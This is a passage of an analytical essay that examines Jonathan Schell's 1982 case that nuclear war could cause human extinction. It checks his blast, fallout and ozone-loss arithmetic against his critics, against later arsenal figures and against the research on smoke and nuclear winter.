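# Jonathan Schell's "A Republic of Insects and Grass": the physical case that nuclear war could end the human species

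## The 1982 essay and its picture of an attacked country: blast, fire and fallout

"A Republic of Insects and Grass", an essay by the American journalist Jonathan Schell, describes what would happen to people and the earth in a full-scale nuclear war, in which the nuclear powers use most of their weapons. The New Yorker ran it in February 1982, and Knopf published it that April as the first of three essays in a book. Some American officials were then talking of nuclear war as something a country could survive. According to a much later review in The New Republic, the Reagan administration official T. K. Jones told a journalist in 1981 that with enough shovels to go around "everyone's going to make it".

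Leaders in Washington and Moscow had spent decades calling nuclear war the end of the world, and in *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) asked what they meant by this. He separated four outcomes: the ruin of the nations at war, the end of civilization, the extinction of the human species, and the death of all life on the planet. He complained that politicians used these more or less interchangeably, although each might call for a different political response. In the essay, he tries to determine the most severe of these outcomes that the evidence supports.

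Schell was a reporter working from other people's science. For the effects of single bombs, he used the US government's standard textbook, *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, in the 1977 edition by Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan, and *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), which the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. For effects on the whole earth, he relied on a 1975 report by the National Academy of Sciences, and for radiation damage to plants and animals, on a 1970 symposium at Brookhaven National Laboratory. He also interviewed scientists, including Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who chaired the Union of Concerned Scientists.

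Schell sorted the damage by its reach. Five effects occur near the explosion: an initial burst of nuclear radiation; an electromagnetic pulse, which damages electrical equipment; a thermal pulse of intense light and heat; a blast wave; and local fallout, the radioactive debris that comes down within about a day, mostly downwind. Three more effects reach the whole earth but become serious only when thousands of bombs go off. Worldwide fallout rises high into the atmosphere and settles over months or years. Dust lifted into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, would cool the surface. The explosions would also destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Schell said explicitly that the survival of the species depends on the global effects. Blast, fire and local fallout determine what happens to the countries under attack.

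### From one bomb to ten thousand

Schell's basic unit is a one-megaton air burst. A megaton (Mt) is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT, about eighty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and an air burst is an explosion high enough that the fireball does not touch the ground. Set off 8,500 feet above the Empire State Building, such a bomb would gut or flatten almost every building within 4.4 miles, an area of 61 square miles where the blast raises the air pressure by at least five pounds per square inch. Heavy damage would extend to about eight miles. The heat would give third-degree burns to anyone in the open within nine miles and ignite newspapers and dry leaves within nine and a half miles, an area of some 280 square miles.

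Schell expected the fires to merge into a mass fire, which uses up the air in shelters and makes them lethally hot. At Hiroshima, people who could still walk had a good chance of reaching undamaged areas before the fires merged. With fires starting more than nine miles from the centre and the streets full of burning rubble, he thought few New Yorkers would have that chance.

If the same bomb explodes on the ground, the blast doesn't reach as far, but the fireball sucks up earth and debris that return as fallout. In a steady wind of 15 miles an hour, the lethal plume would be about 150 miles long and up to 15 miles wide. The radiation dose towards its far end would be around 500 rems (5 sieverts in modern units), enough to kill about half of healthy young adults if received in a short time. The Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs both burst in the air and left little local fallout, so they offer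 little guidance here, and nobody has seen a whole population fall ill with radiation sickness at once.

Schell put the world's arsenals at about 50,000 warheads and 20,000 megatons, and imagined half of that explosive power landing on the United States. Neither superpower published its megatonnage, so he had to estimate the Soviet share. He concluded from tables compiled by a London research institute that Soviet long-range forces could carry 7,000 warheads with a maximum combined yield of just over 17,000 megatons. He assumed that the actual yield was two-thirds of that maximum, or about 11,500 megatons, and that the Soviet Union would hold back 1,000, leaving roughly 10,000 for the attack.

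Kendall told him that one could treat this "without serious distortion" as 10,000 bombs of one megaton each. Two would go to each of about 1,000 hardened targets, mostly missile silos, and a couple of hundred more to other military bases. The nearly 8,000 left over would be enough to put a megaton on every community in the country down to 1,500 inhabitants. The sums then run like this:

- About 60 per cent of Americans, some 135 million people, lived on 18,000 square miles of urban land. At 61 square miles a bomb, 300 bombs cover it (300 × 61 = 18,300). That is 3 per cent of the attack.
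- All 10,000 bombs together wreck 610,000 square miles, about a sixth of the country's 3.6 million.
- At 280 square miles a bomb, heat strong enough to start fires reaches 2.8 million square miles. This is presumably where his "three-quarters of the country" comes from.
- If every bomb bursts on the ground and the fallout spreads evenly, the average dose in the first week exceeds 10,000 rems, twenty times the dose that kills half of those exposed.

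The multiplication underestimates how many bombs the attacker would need. Equal circles must overlap to cover an area completely, and their combined area is at least 21 per cent larger than the area they cover. The attacker would therefore need about 360 bombs rather than 300 even if all the cities lay in one compact block, and more for hundreds of scattered cities. This hardly matters for the cities, since well over 9,000 bombs would remain.

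It matters more for the estimate that the bombs would wreck a sixth of the country. That estimate assumes the areas they destroy don't overlap, but in Kendall's own plan two bombs hit every silo and dozens hit New York. It also assumes 10,000 bombs, when the Soviet force had about 7,000 warheads, and a given total yield wrecks less ground when it is divided among fewer, larger explosions. By Schell's own figures, a 20-megaton bomb flattens some 450 square miles, only about seven times as much as a one-megaton bomb.

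The blast and fallout calculations also describe two different attacks. Air bursts maximise blast but leave little local fallout, while ground bursts produce more local fallout and less blast damage. Schell acknowledged this trade-off, and said an enemy might choose to use only ground bursts if it wanted to eliminate the United States "as a biological" entity as well as a political one. The same attack could not flatten a sixth of the country and produce 10,000 rems of fallout radiation, at least not with both effects at full strength.

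### Where the title comes from

American government agencies had paid for experiments that irradiated plants and animals to find the dose that killed them. Schell took most of his figures from the Brookhaven symposium. The figures are in rads, which for fallout are roughly equal to rems.

| Living thing | Lethal dose (rads) |
|---|---|
| Cattle in pasture | 180 |
| Sheep in pasture | 240 |
| Horses in pasture | 350 |
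| Swine | 550 |
| Poultry | 800 |
| Fish | 1,100 to 5,600 |
| Spring wheat seedlings | 3,090 |
| Deciduous trees (80 per cent of species) | 2,000 to 8,000 |
| Grasses | 6,000 to 33,000 |
| Insects (most known cases) | 2,000 to 100,000 |

An average of 10,000 rads is far above the lethal dose for every mammal and bird in the table, and for pines, which are about as sensitive as mammals. Most deciduous trees would die too. Their death is more likely because fallout also gives off beta particles, fast electrons that burn the surface of leaves, and a plant exposed to both kinds of radiation may withstand only half the gamma dose listed. Much of the grass would survive, as would many insects, including plant-eating species with very high tolerances, which would multiply once the birds were gone. Schell therefore concludes that the country would begin its postwar existence as "a republic of insects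 and grass".

The phrase "a republic of insects and grass" describes one country in the first months after one very heavy attack. Schell called the long-run pattern of surviving life an imponderable, and he did not base his case for human extinction on this passage.

Schell added that attacks on nuclear reactors would cause longer contamination, because a bomb's radioactivity fades fast while a reactor holds large amounts of material that stays radioactive for decades. Citing the physicists Steven Fetter and Kosta Tsipis, he reported that a year after a one-megaton ground burst on a large reactor, 1,700 square miles would still give a dose of more than 50 rems a year, compared with 26 square miles for the bomb alone. The United States had 76 nuclear plants at the time. In *The global health effects of nuclear war* (1982), Brian Martin, an Australian scientist active in the peace movement,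 agreed about the danger but pointed out that reactor cores are so well protected that only a deliberate and very accurate strike would disperse one, and that most large reactors were in countries likely to be at war anyway.

Radiation doses away from the war zone would be small. Schell cited the Academy's estimate that a 10,000 Mt war would give each person in the Northern Hemisphere about 4 rems over 20 to 30 years, and each person in the Southern Hemisphere a third of that. The death rate from cancer would rise by 2 per cent, and serious genetic disease by up to about 2 per cent. Doses in some "hot spots" would be many times higher.

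Debris that takes a year or more to come down from the stratosphere loses nearly all its radioactivity before it lands. Martin explained that the activity of fallout falls tenfold each time its age increases sevenfold, so after two weeks it is at a thousandth of its level one hour after the explosion.

Martin estimated the dose differently, by scaling up from the atmospheric bomb tests of the 1950s and early 1960s. Those tests released 430 Mt and are giving people in the Northern Hemisphere about two millisieverts (0.2 rem) over 30 years, so he estimated about 20 millisieverts for a 4,000 Mt war. Scaling to 10,000 Mt the same way gives 4.6 rems, close to the Academy's 4 and about one and a half times the natural dose over the same period. He expected the smaller war to cause between 600,000 and 1.7 million extra cancer deaths, and warned that such figures could be ten times too high or too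 low. Even ten times as many deaths would fall far short of extinction. Worldwide fallout, which kills everyone in the novel *On the Beach*, is probably the least likely cause of extinction on the whole list.

### What the critics disputed

Martin (1983), in *The fate of extinction arguments*, granted that a 10,000 Mt attack on the United States could kill three-quarters of the population or more, but he did not believe such an attack could happen. He put the entire Soviet arsenal at around 7,500 Mt and doubted that even half would arrive after losses to American strikes, air defences and missile failures. He also did not accept the fallout average, because some of the weapons would burst in the air, the fallout would miss many areas, and most American houses had basements, which could cut the dose by a factor of ten or more.

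Each of these points matters less on its own than it seems to. A basement reduces a dose of 10,000 rems to 1,000, which Martin himself counted as fatal to everyone exposed. But the combined effect is large. If 3,750 Mt arrive, half of his total, the average first-week dose drops to about 3,750 rems outdoors and 375 in a basement, which is below the level that kills half of healthy adults. Air bursts and the uneven spread of fallout lower the dose further in many places. On those assumptions, his conclusion that at least several tens of millions of Americans would live through such an attack seems sound, provided that they can stay below ground for weeks and find food when they come up.

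OTA's figures also support Schell's picture, though less clearly. For a very large Soviet attack on military and economic targets, US government studies estimated that 70 to 160 million Americans, or 35 to 77 per cent of the population, would die within 30 days. Deliberately targeting people could kill another 20 to 30 million. Under the highest estimates, about nine in ten Americans would be dead within a month, which is close to Schell's picture, but under the lowest nearly two-thirds would still be alive. The range reflects different assumptions about where people are, how well they shelter and what the attacker targets. Military planners also left fire damage out of their calculations because they considered it too hard to predict, and OTA expected millions more people, perhaps tens of millions, to die in the following months.

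Martin's other objection, which bears more directly on extinction, was that a 10,000 Mt attack on the United States would take more megatonnage than he thought the Soviet Union had, leaving nothing for Europe, China or Japan. Schell had written that tens of megatons would annihilate most European countries, and Martin called this a big jump with no justification. By Schell's own figures, fifty one-megaton air bursts would wreck about 3,000 square miles, enough to ruin the cities of a mid-sized country but leave most of its countryside standing. If the same fifty bombs burst on the ground, they could spread lethal fallout over some 50,000 square miles, roughly the area of England. Schell's claim therefore holds only if the bombs burst on the ground, the winds are favourable and people have no shelter.

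Samuel Cohen, a physicist who had spent his career on nuclear weapons, was harsher. In *Irresponsible Warnings*, his review of the book for Reason, he objected to the 20-megaton bombs that Schell thought more likely than one-megaton bombs to fall on New York. He wrote that the Soviet Union had not tested at that size for almost twenty years and had pledged since 1974 to keep its tests below 150 kilotons, less than a sixth of a megaton. He mocked Schell for giving a burn area as precise as 2,460 square miles, saying that specialists could not predict such effects to even one significant figure. He also quoted a Soviet military journal, according to which the aim was to destroy weapons and paralyse war production, not to create heaps of ruins.

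Cohen was probably right about the big bombs, but Schell's national calculation uses one-megaton bombs, so leaving out the big ones would only subtract whatever they contributed to the total. Schell's figures are falsely precise, but this changes little. If each bomb wrecked half the area he assumed, it would take 600 bombs to cover the cities instead of 300. The objection about doctrine is weaker than it looks, because factories stand where people live. OTA's estimate of 70 to 160 million dead is for an attack on military and economic targets that was not intended to kill civilians.

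Schell started by assuming that the Soviet Union would use most of its weapons and that cities would be among the targets. He called these assumptions "not predictions but postulates", and chose them because they showed the full extent of the danger. He acknowledged that real bombs would not fall evenly and that remote areas might receive no fallout at all.

Schell also spent several pages on smaller attacks. If the strike on civilian targets stayed in the low hundreds of megatons, he wrote, tens of millions of people might survive the first weeks, but the country's economy would be almost completely destroyed. A city bus driver, for example, would suddenly have to grow his own food. Someone who left a shelter after three months, in a place where the fallout would eventually deliver 10,000 rems, would still receive about 300 rems over a lifetime. Edward Radford, a specialist in radiation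 and health, told Schell that such a dose would give just about everybody cancer of some kind and might kill half of them.

OTA also looked at an even narrower attack, on missile silos and other nuclear forces, in which fallout would cause nearly all the deaths. Up to 20 million Americans could die, and even in the best imaginable case, more than a million people would die in whichever country was attacked.

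### The same sums with the arsenals of 2026

The stockpiles behind these calculations have since shrunk. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running tally by the Federation of American Scientists, estimate that the world total fell from a peak of about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026. Of these, 9,745 are in military stockpiles and the rest await dismantling. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, counted 4,012 warheads deployed on missiles or at bomber bases, with 2,100 to 2,200 of them ready for launch at short notice. The number of usable warheads is now rising slowly again. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

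Explosive power has fallen faster than warhead numbers because the multi-megaton bombs are mostly gone. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) equates the yield of all usable warheads to more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs. If the Hiroshima bomb yielded 12.5 to 15 kilotons, the world total is roughly 1,700 to 2,000 Mt. That is a tenth or less of Schell's total, and at most a fifth of the yield used in the attack he imagined on the United States alone.

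His case about the cities survives this. An average warhead today comes to about 0.2 Mt and, by the scaling in his own figures, would wreck about 20 square miles. Some 900 of them would cover his 18,000 square miles of urban America, and Russia has about 1,800 long-range warheads deployed. (American cities have spread since 1980, and some of those warheads would go to silos, so the margin is thinner than it looks.)

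Russia's arsenal is now too small to produce the nationwide fallout that gave the essay its title. If Russia exploded every deployed long-range warhead at ground level in the United States, and these had the average yield, the same crude scaling gives a mean first-week dose of around 350 rems. Adding everything else in the Russian military stockpile brings it to about 900. Doses near the silos and downwind of them would be far higher than these averages. A dose of 900 rems is lethal to most people caught in the open and to cattle, sheep and horses at pasture, but it is less than half of what it takes to kill most deciduous trees.

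## Ozone loss: the effect on which Schell's global case rested

Schell wrote that the issue for human survival was "the habitability of the earth", and he considered ozone loss the most important of the direct global effects.

Ozone is oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. The atmosphere holds only a few parts per million of it, mostly in the stratosphere. When ozone thins, UV-B is the band of ultraviolet that increases most at the ground. It burns skin and damages DNA.

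Schell quoted Glasstone's textbook, according to which life as we know it could not exist without ozone "except possibly in the ocean". He added that life seems to have moved onto land only once the ozone layer was dense enough to protect it, and asked whether heavy ozone loss might make life disappear from the land. He admitted that nobody could answer this with confidence. The comparison with the early earth is weaker than it looks, because the early earth had little or no ozone, whereas Schell's highest estimate for a nuclear war was a loss of 70 per cent, perhaps more in the first months.

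### How a bomb destroys ozone

In the extreme heat of a nuclear fireball, nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitric oxide (NO). If the air cooled slowly, the nitric oxide would break down again. In fact it cools within seconds, so much of the nitric oxide survives and rises with the fireball. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues (1986), in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, put the output at about 5,000 tonnes per megaton, give or take a factor of two. In the stratosphere, nitric oxide takes part in two reactions:

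- NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂
- NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

Nitric oxide destroys ozone through two reactions, which together turn an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. The nitric oxide comes out unchanged and can go on to destroy more ozone, so a small amount can destroy a lot of it. The stratosphere already contains natural nitric oxide, most of which comes from nitrous oxide that soil bacteria give off. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* (1975), this natural nitric oxide causes 50 to 70 per cent of normal ozone destruction. Pittock and colleagues estimated that 400 to 900 Mt of explosions would double the natural amount of nitrogen oxides. At that rate, 10,000 Mt would multiply it by 12 to 26.

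Nitric oxide destroys ozone only if it rises high enough. Below about 23 kilometres, the reaction between nitrogen dioxide and free oxygen atoms is slow compared with the air movements that carry ozone around. Below about 12 kilometres, nitrogen oxides help create ozone, as they do in city smog. Larger bombs send their clouds higher. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote that part of the cloud enters the stratosphere once the yield passes about 30 kilotons, but that nearly all of it does so only at yields of 2 to 5 megatons or more. A thousand megatons in big bombs is therefore much worse for ozone than the same total in small ones.

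The figure of 5,000 tonnes of nitric oxide per megaton comes from theory alone. *Chemistry*, a chapter of a 1985 National Academies report on how nuclear war would affect the atmosphere, noted that nobody had tried to check it by experiment. Air samples taken after a 4 Mt Chinese test in 1976 implied about ten times as much nitric oxide as the theory predicts, and the report's committee had no explanation.

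### How the danger came to light

Concern that nitrogen oxides could deplete the ozone layer began with aircraft. In *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides*, Johnston concluded that if 500 supersonic airliners released their exhaust at 20 kilometres for two years, the effect on ozone would be too large to neglect. Henry Foley and Malvin Ruderman, physicists at Columbia University, realised that nuclear bombs also produce nitrogen oxides. They looked for a drop in ozone after the atmospheric bomb tests, but the results were inconclusive.

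The 1961–62 tests settled so little because most of their nitric oxide lay low in the stratosphere and far to the north, where it could have removed at most a few per cent of the ozone. *Effect of nuclear explosions on stratospheric nitric oxide and ozone* used balloon and aircraft samples of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the bombs, to work out where the nitric oxide had gone.

Schell took his estimate from the National Research Council's *Long-term worldwide effects of multiple nuclear-weapons detonations*, the 1975 Academy report. For a 10,000 Mt war in the Northern Hemisphere, the Academy estimated that nitric oxide in the stratosphere would rise to 5 to 50 times its normal level, and that the Northern Hemisphere would lose 30 to 70 per cent of its ozone and the Southern 20 to 40 per cent. Schell wrote that the ozone could take as long as thirty years to return to normal. He did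 not mention the shorter estimate of 3 to 10 years, which the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had requested the study, gave in its own summary. Perhaps the longer figure includes the time needed to recover the last few per cent.

Schell asked Michael McElroy, an atmospheric physicist at Harvard, whether the 1975 estimate still held. McElroy told him that estimates of the harm from nitrogen oxides had fallen after 1975 and risen again since about 1977. Nobody had redone the calculation for a nuclear war, but McElroy guessed that the 1975 figures "would not be far off".

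### Sunburn, blindness and damaged crops

Ozone loss kills nobody directly, so the case for extinction depends on what the extra ultraviolet light does to living things. Schell's evidence here is very uneven. He had some laboratory results:

- Tomatoes, beans, peas and onions died or were "severely scalded" under strong ultraviolet light, although other crops were quite resistant.
- Mice that Frederick Urbach, who taught medicine at Temple University, repeatedly exposed to ultraviolet light developed opaque corneas.
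- The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardi* dives when the sun comes out from behind a cloud. Experiments by the biologist D. Stuart Nachtwey and colleagues indicated that with 16 per cent less ozone, the light would kill it before it got deep enough.

Schell places the alga in the ocean, but it lives in soil and fresh water. The example shows that a fairly small ozone loss can kill an organism that depends on swimming out of the light, but not how much of the marine food chain would also die.

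According to the Academy, disabling sunburn would take ten minutes at 70 per cent ozone loss. It also said that anyone without eye protection would get snow blindness, a painful burn of the eye that can last several days and to which people don't build up resistance. Schell concluded that survivors who left their fallout shelters would have to go straight back in, and would starve because they couldn't grow food. This doesn't follow, because clothing protects skin, people can work at dusk, and a strip of wood or cloth with narrow slits makes usable goggles. Farming like this would be miserable and slow, especially for people already short of food, but it would be possible.

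Most of the frightening claims were extrapolations. Urbach thought ozone losses much above 50 per cent would begin to injure corneas, and that mammals, birds and insects would go blind as his mice had. Schell pictured billions of blinded animals stumbling around while plants failed for lack of pollinators, but nobody had tested this on wild animals. The Academy said it didn't know whether people and other vertebrates could tolerate the extra vitamin D their skin would make, and urgently recommended research. Schell reported that the experiments had not been done, but at the end of the essay he still listed vitamin D poisoning as a possible consequence.

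Martyn Caldwell, who had chaired a large government study of ultraviolet damage, told Schell there were too few experiments to generalise about the fate of living things. The Academy said only that "under extreme circumstances" some habitats could lose all their living organisms.

Martin replied that blindness is no more common at the equator than at mid-latitudes, in people or in animals, even though ultraviolet light at the equator passes through only about half as much ozone. A war would also remove ozone mainly from the northern mid-latitudes, which have more to begin with. He rejected the other dangers on Schell's list for similar reasons.

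This argument is strong for ozone losses of up to about 50 per cent, which would give Chicago or Kyiv roughly the ultraviolet exposure of Nairobi. It is also evidence against vitamin D poisoning, which people in the tropics don't suffer from. It fails at a 70 per cent loss, because sunlight at mid-latitudes would then pass through about 40 per cent less ozone than it does at the equator today. It also applies better to eyes than to crops, since wheat and peas bred for cool countries have never been exposed to equatorial sunlight. Schell anticipated part of this when he wrote that organisms might adapt to a slow change but not to a sudden one.

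### The estimates come down

In 1979, before Schell wrote, OTA revised the Academy's warning because researchers had changed their models of the upper atmosphere and the superpowers were replacing very large warheads with several smaller ones. Serious ozone loss now seemed likely only if a thousand or more bombs of well over a megaton went off, or if bombs exploded at high altitude. OTA added that this did not rule out the danger and that the theory would probably change again. It also wrote that the Academy's 1975 conclusions still held, except for those on ozone.

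Schell quoted OTA's remark that what is not known matters most, but his discussion of ozone omits this revision. McElroy's comments cover the change in the chemistry but not in the warheads. The omission is serious because OTA made its exception for the effect on which Schell's case most depends.

Martin also pointed to the shrinking warheads, and judged that the threat to human life from ultraviolet light was, for the time being, negligible. The 1985 committee put numbers on the difference. The National Academies chapter compares its own results with those of several other groups:

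| War modelled | Total yield (Mt) | Largest ozone loss (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| The Academy's 1975 war: 5,000 bombs of 1 Mt and 500 of 10 Mt | 10,000 | 65 (at 45° north) |
| All American and Soviet strategic weapons | 10,600 | 51 |
| Only the strategic weapons above 0.8 Mt | 5,670 | 42 |
| Only the strategic weapons of 0.8 Mt or less | 4,930 | 16 |
| The committee's main case, with no weapon above 1.5 Mt | 6,500 | 17 |
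| The same, plus 100 bombs of 20 Mt | 8,500 | 43 |
| A war that leaves most of its nitric oxide below 12 km | 5,740 | about 0 |

McElroy's guess about the chemistry looks right in this case. When researchers reran the 1975 war with the models of the early 1980s, they got an ozone loss of 65 per cent, near the top of the Academy's original range. Most of the difference between 65 and 17 per cent comes from the size of the bombs. Half of the megatonnage in the Academy's war came from ten-megaton bombs, which are far more damaging to ozone than the 10,000 one-megaton bombs in Schell's attack on the United States. Schell's blast and ozone figures are therefore for different wars.

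In the committee's main case, ozone loss peaks after one year, and half of the lost ozone returns within the next two years. The committee expected winds to fill the temporary "ozone holes" above the explosions within hours. Its model could not track nitrogen oxides into the Southern Hemisphere, but the committee cited an estimate of around 15 per cent loss there for a war that produced somewhat more nitric oxide than its own larger case. That estimate is below the Academy's 20 to 40 per cent, and it matters for extinction because most people in the south would be far from the fighting.

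Knox (1984) circulated a summary at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*, which lists McElroy as a committee member. In it, the committee wrote that the kinds of war that were plausible had changed since 1975, and that the Academy had not recognised the importance of fires and smoke in 1975.

### Smoke as a cause of ozone loss

The 1985 committee calculated ozone loss as if the stratosphere would go on circulating normally. Its members knew that smoke might change the circulation, but couldn't say how. Once climate models could simulate smoke rising into the upper stratosphere, the estimates went up again, for a different reason.

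Mills, Toon and colleagues (2008), in *Massive global ozone loss predicted following regional nuclear conflict*, modelled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. Such bombs are too small to lift their nitric oxide into the stratosphere, and the model left it out. It started instead with 5 teragrams (Tg), or 5 million tonnes, of soot from burning cities. The soot absorbs sunlight, heats the air around it and rises. In the model, stratospheric temperatures stay 30 to 60°C above normal for the first year, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. At the heights where ozone is most plentiful, it reacts three to six times as fast with free oxygen atoms and two to four times as fast with the nitric oxide that is naturally present. The stratosphere's circulation also slows to less than half its usual rate, which keeps nitrogen oxides there for longer.

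The model gave a global ozone loss of 20 to 25 per cent lasting five years, with losses of 25 to 45 per cent at mid-latitudes and 50 to 70 per cent in the far north. Substantial losses continued for another five years. The tropics lost only about 10 per cent, because thinner ozone lets ultraviolet light reach deeper into the atmosphere, where it makes new ozone. The modelled war used 1.5 Mt of explosives but destroyed more ozone than the 1985 committee had expected from 6,500 Mt. Mills and colleagues cited an estimate that a 40 per cent loss at 45° north would raise DNA damage by 213 per cent and plant damage by 132 per cent. By Martin's comparison, the damage would still be no worse than at the equator today.

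For a full-scale war that puts 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, simulations from 2021 give a peak loss of 75 per cent worldwide and 65 per cent in the tropics, with the ozone layer taking about 15 years to recover. So much smoke also blocks the light that makes new ozone. Nitric oxide from the bombs and fires adds only about 5 per cent to the loss, and only for the first few years. (For 5 Tg, the newer model agrees with a peak loss of about 25 per cent and has the ozone recovering in 12 years.)

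So the loss could be as large as Schell feared in the north and much larger in the south, although nitric oxide from the bombs would not be the main cause. The effects on the ground would also come in a different order. For the first few years, smoke would block up to 90 per cent of the harmful ultraviolet light, so people leaving shelters would not burn in ten minutes. For about four years they would be at risk of vitamin D deficiency, rather than the vitamin D poisoning that Schell worried about.

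Smoke would block the ultraviolet at first, but it would clear before the ozone recovered. Average UV-B would peak eight or nine years after the war, at about 20 per cent above normal. In the tropics, the UV index would exceed 35 for about four years. The World Health Organization counts 11 and above as extreme, and the highest monthly value in the same model for today's world is 26, so even tropical plants and animals would face ultraviolet levels they have never lived under. In the smaller war, there would be too little smoke to block the ultraviolet, so it would rise straight away.

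The effect of this on food is still poorly known. Ultraviolet light slows photosynthesis in plants and plankton, but most crop models leave it out, as did the ocean model in the 2021 simulations. Some plants protect themselves by making more pigment, and diatoms, a major group of plankton, have silica shells that may shield them. Many of the smaller plankton have no known protection. The danger to wild animals' eyes is also still only inferred. For 5 Tg, the light that clouds the lens of a pig's eye in the laboratory increases by up to 19 per cent, which is far from enough to show that the world's animals would go blind.

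All of these results depend on the amount of soot. When Mills and colleagues ran their model with 1 Tg instead of 5, the global loss peaked at 8 per cent, and ozone was within a few per cent of normal by the sixth year.

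## Smoke, cooling and famine: the effect found after the book

Schell expected a full-scale nuclear war to cool the earth slightly. Changes to the ozone layer would lower the temperature by at most about one degree Fahrenheit, and dust and smoke from the explosions would lower it by another, for a total of about 2°F (1.1°C). He thought even this much cooling was serious, because it could cut the growth of deciduous forests by as much as a fifth, shift the Asian monsoons and end wheat-growing in Canada. The 1975 Academy report could not rule out a "dramatic" change in climate, and said that no adequate models existed to predict one.

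Schell describes an attack on the United States in which mushroom clouds cover up to a third of the country and day turns to night. Fires then break out in the ruined cities and in every forest dry enough to burn, and "simply burn down the United States". He never connects the smoke from those fires with a much larger effect, a dark and freezing world. He did write that his list of consequences was probably incomplete, and this effect, the most important addition to it, was found within months.

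### How smoke entered the subject

Meteorologists already knew that smoke from a big forest fire could dim the sun thousands of miles downwind. In 1950, smoke from a fire in western Canada lowered temperatures in Washington by several degrees Celsius. According to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, a history of climate science, Paul Crutzen, a chemist at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry, worried that the 1975 report had concentrated on dust and not fully accounted for smoke. He and John Birks of the University of Colorado published a first estimate in the journal Ambio in mid-1982, shortly after Schell's book came out. They estimated that burning forests alone could produce 200 to 400 million tonnes of smoke, enough to cut midday sunlight at the ground by at least half and perhaps by more than 99 per cent. They didn't calculate how much temperatures would fall.

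Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan added smoke to the models of atmospheric dust they had from work on volcanoes, Mars and the extinction of the dinosaurs. *Nuclear winter*, published in Science in December 1983, reported that in many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, average light could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Turco coined the phrase "nuclear winter", according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*.

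Sagan's *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) described the scenarios for lay readers. The main one was a war of 5,000 Mt and 10,400 explosions, with a fifth of the yield on urban or industrial targets. Another used only 100 Mt, less than 1 per cent of the world's arsenal, to burn the centres of 100 cities, and it also had devastating effects on the climate. Even the mildest case cooled the northern continents by around 10°C, about as much as an ice age, though for months rather than millennia. Sagan explained that the atmospheric bomb tests had not cooled the climate because they were spread over many years, took place above deserts, tundra and coral atolls, and set no fires.

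The model behind these results treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it had no winds to bring warmth from the oceans or carry smoke away. Sagan acknowledged this limitation and expected that a three-dimensional model would reduce the cooling in the north by about 30 per cent, for instance from a drop of 40°C to one of 30°C.

### From burning streets to a dark sky

The severity of a nuclear winter depends on five quantities: the area that burns, the fuel per square metre, the share of that fuel that becomes soot, the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere, and how long it stays there. Multiplying the first four gives the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere, so if the estimate of each is double the true value, the estimate of that amount is sixteen times the true value.

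Sagan's main scenario shows how the first three combine. In it, 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities burn, with 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre, or 1,200 million tonnes in all. About 1.1 per cent of that fuel rises as smoke, which makes 13 million tonnes. Another 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs burn, with only 15 kilograms of fuel per square metre, but 3.6 per cent of it becomes smoke, which adds 124 million tonnes. Suburbs therefore produce about nine-tenths of the city smoke. This mattered later because fires with little fuel per square metre may be too weak to lift their smoke very high.

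Height determines how long the soot lasts. Rain washes it out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but there is no rain in the stratosphere, where sunlight warms the soot and keeps it rising, as in the ozone models. Satellites recorded this on a small scale after forest fires in western Canada in 2017. A smoke plume rose from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, and satellites could still detect it after more than eight months. But it disappeared faster than a standard model predicted, apparently because ozone destroys the non-black part of the smoke.

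The soot's effect on sunlight is easy to estimate from its mass per square metre. Spread evenly over the earth's 510 million square kilometres, 150 Tg of soot, the usual figure for a full-scale war, comes to 0.29 grams per square metre, and 5 Tg comes to 0.01 grams. Tami Bond and Robert Bergstrom, who reviewed the measurements in 2006, put the absorption coefficient of fresh soot at about 7.5 square metres per gram. With the sun overhead, the share of direct light that gets through is e^(−7.5m), where m is the soot in grams per square metre. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, its light crosses twice as much soot and the exponent doubles.

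| Soot (Tg) | Grams per square metre | Light blocked, sun overhead | Light blocked, sun at 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 7% | 14% |
| 15 | 0.03 | 20% | 36% |
| 75 | 0.15 | 67% | 89% |
| 150 | 0.29 | 89% | 99% |

Real soot would not spread this evenly, and it would absorb less per gram as the particles clumped together. Still, the arithmetic shows that the effect levels off as the amount of soot grows. Half of the 150 Tg would still block two-thirds of the overhead sun, and the estimate would have to be about ten times too high before the darkening became modest. For 5 Tg, the light blocked is nearly proportional to the soot, so any error in the soot estimate causes a similar error in the predicted climate effect.

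### Forty years of cooling estimates

The National Research Council committee that recalculated the ozone loss in 1985 also studied smoke. In its main scenario, according to the summary Knox circulated, bombs fell on or near about 1,000 of the largest urban areas. Three-quarters of the fuel in the affected areas burned, and moisture in the rising plumes removed half of the city smoke before it could spread. The committee concluded that severe effects were possible, but said it "cannot subscribe with confidence to any specific quantitative conclusions". Knox thought it had still understated the uncertainty about how much smoke the fires would produce, which he suspected was larger than the uncertainty about what happened to the smoke afterwards.

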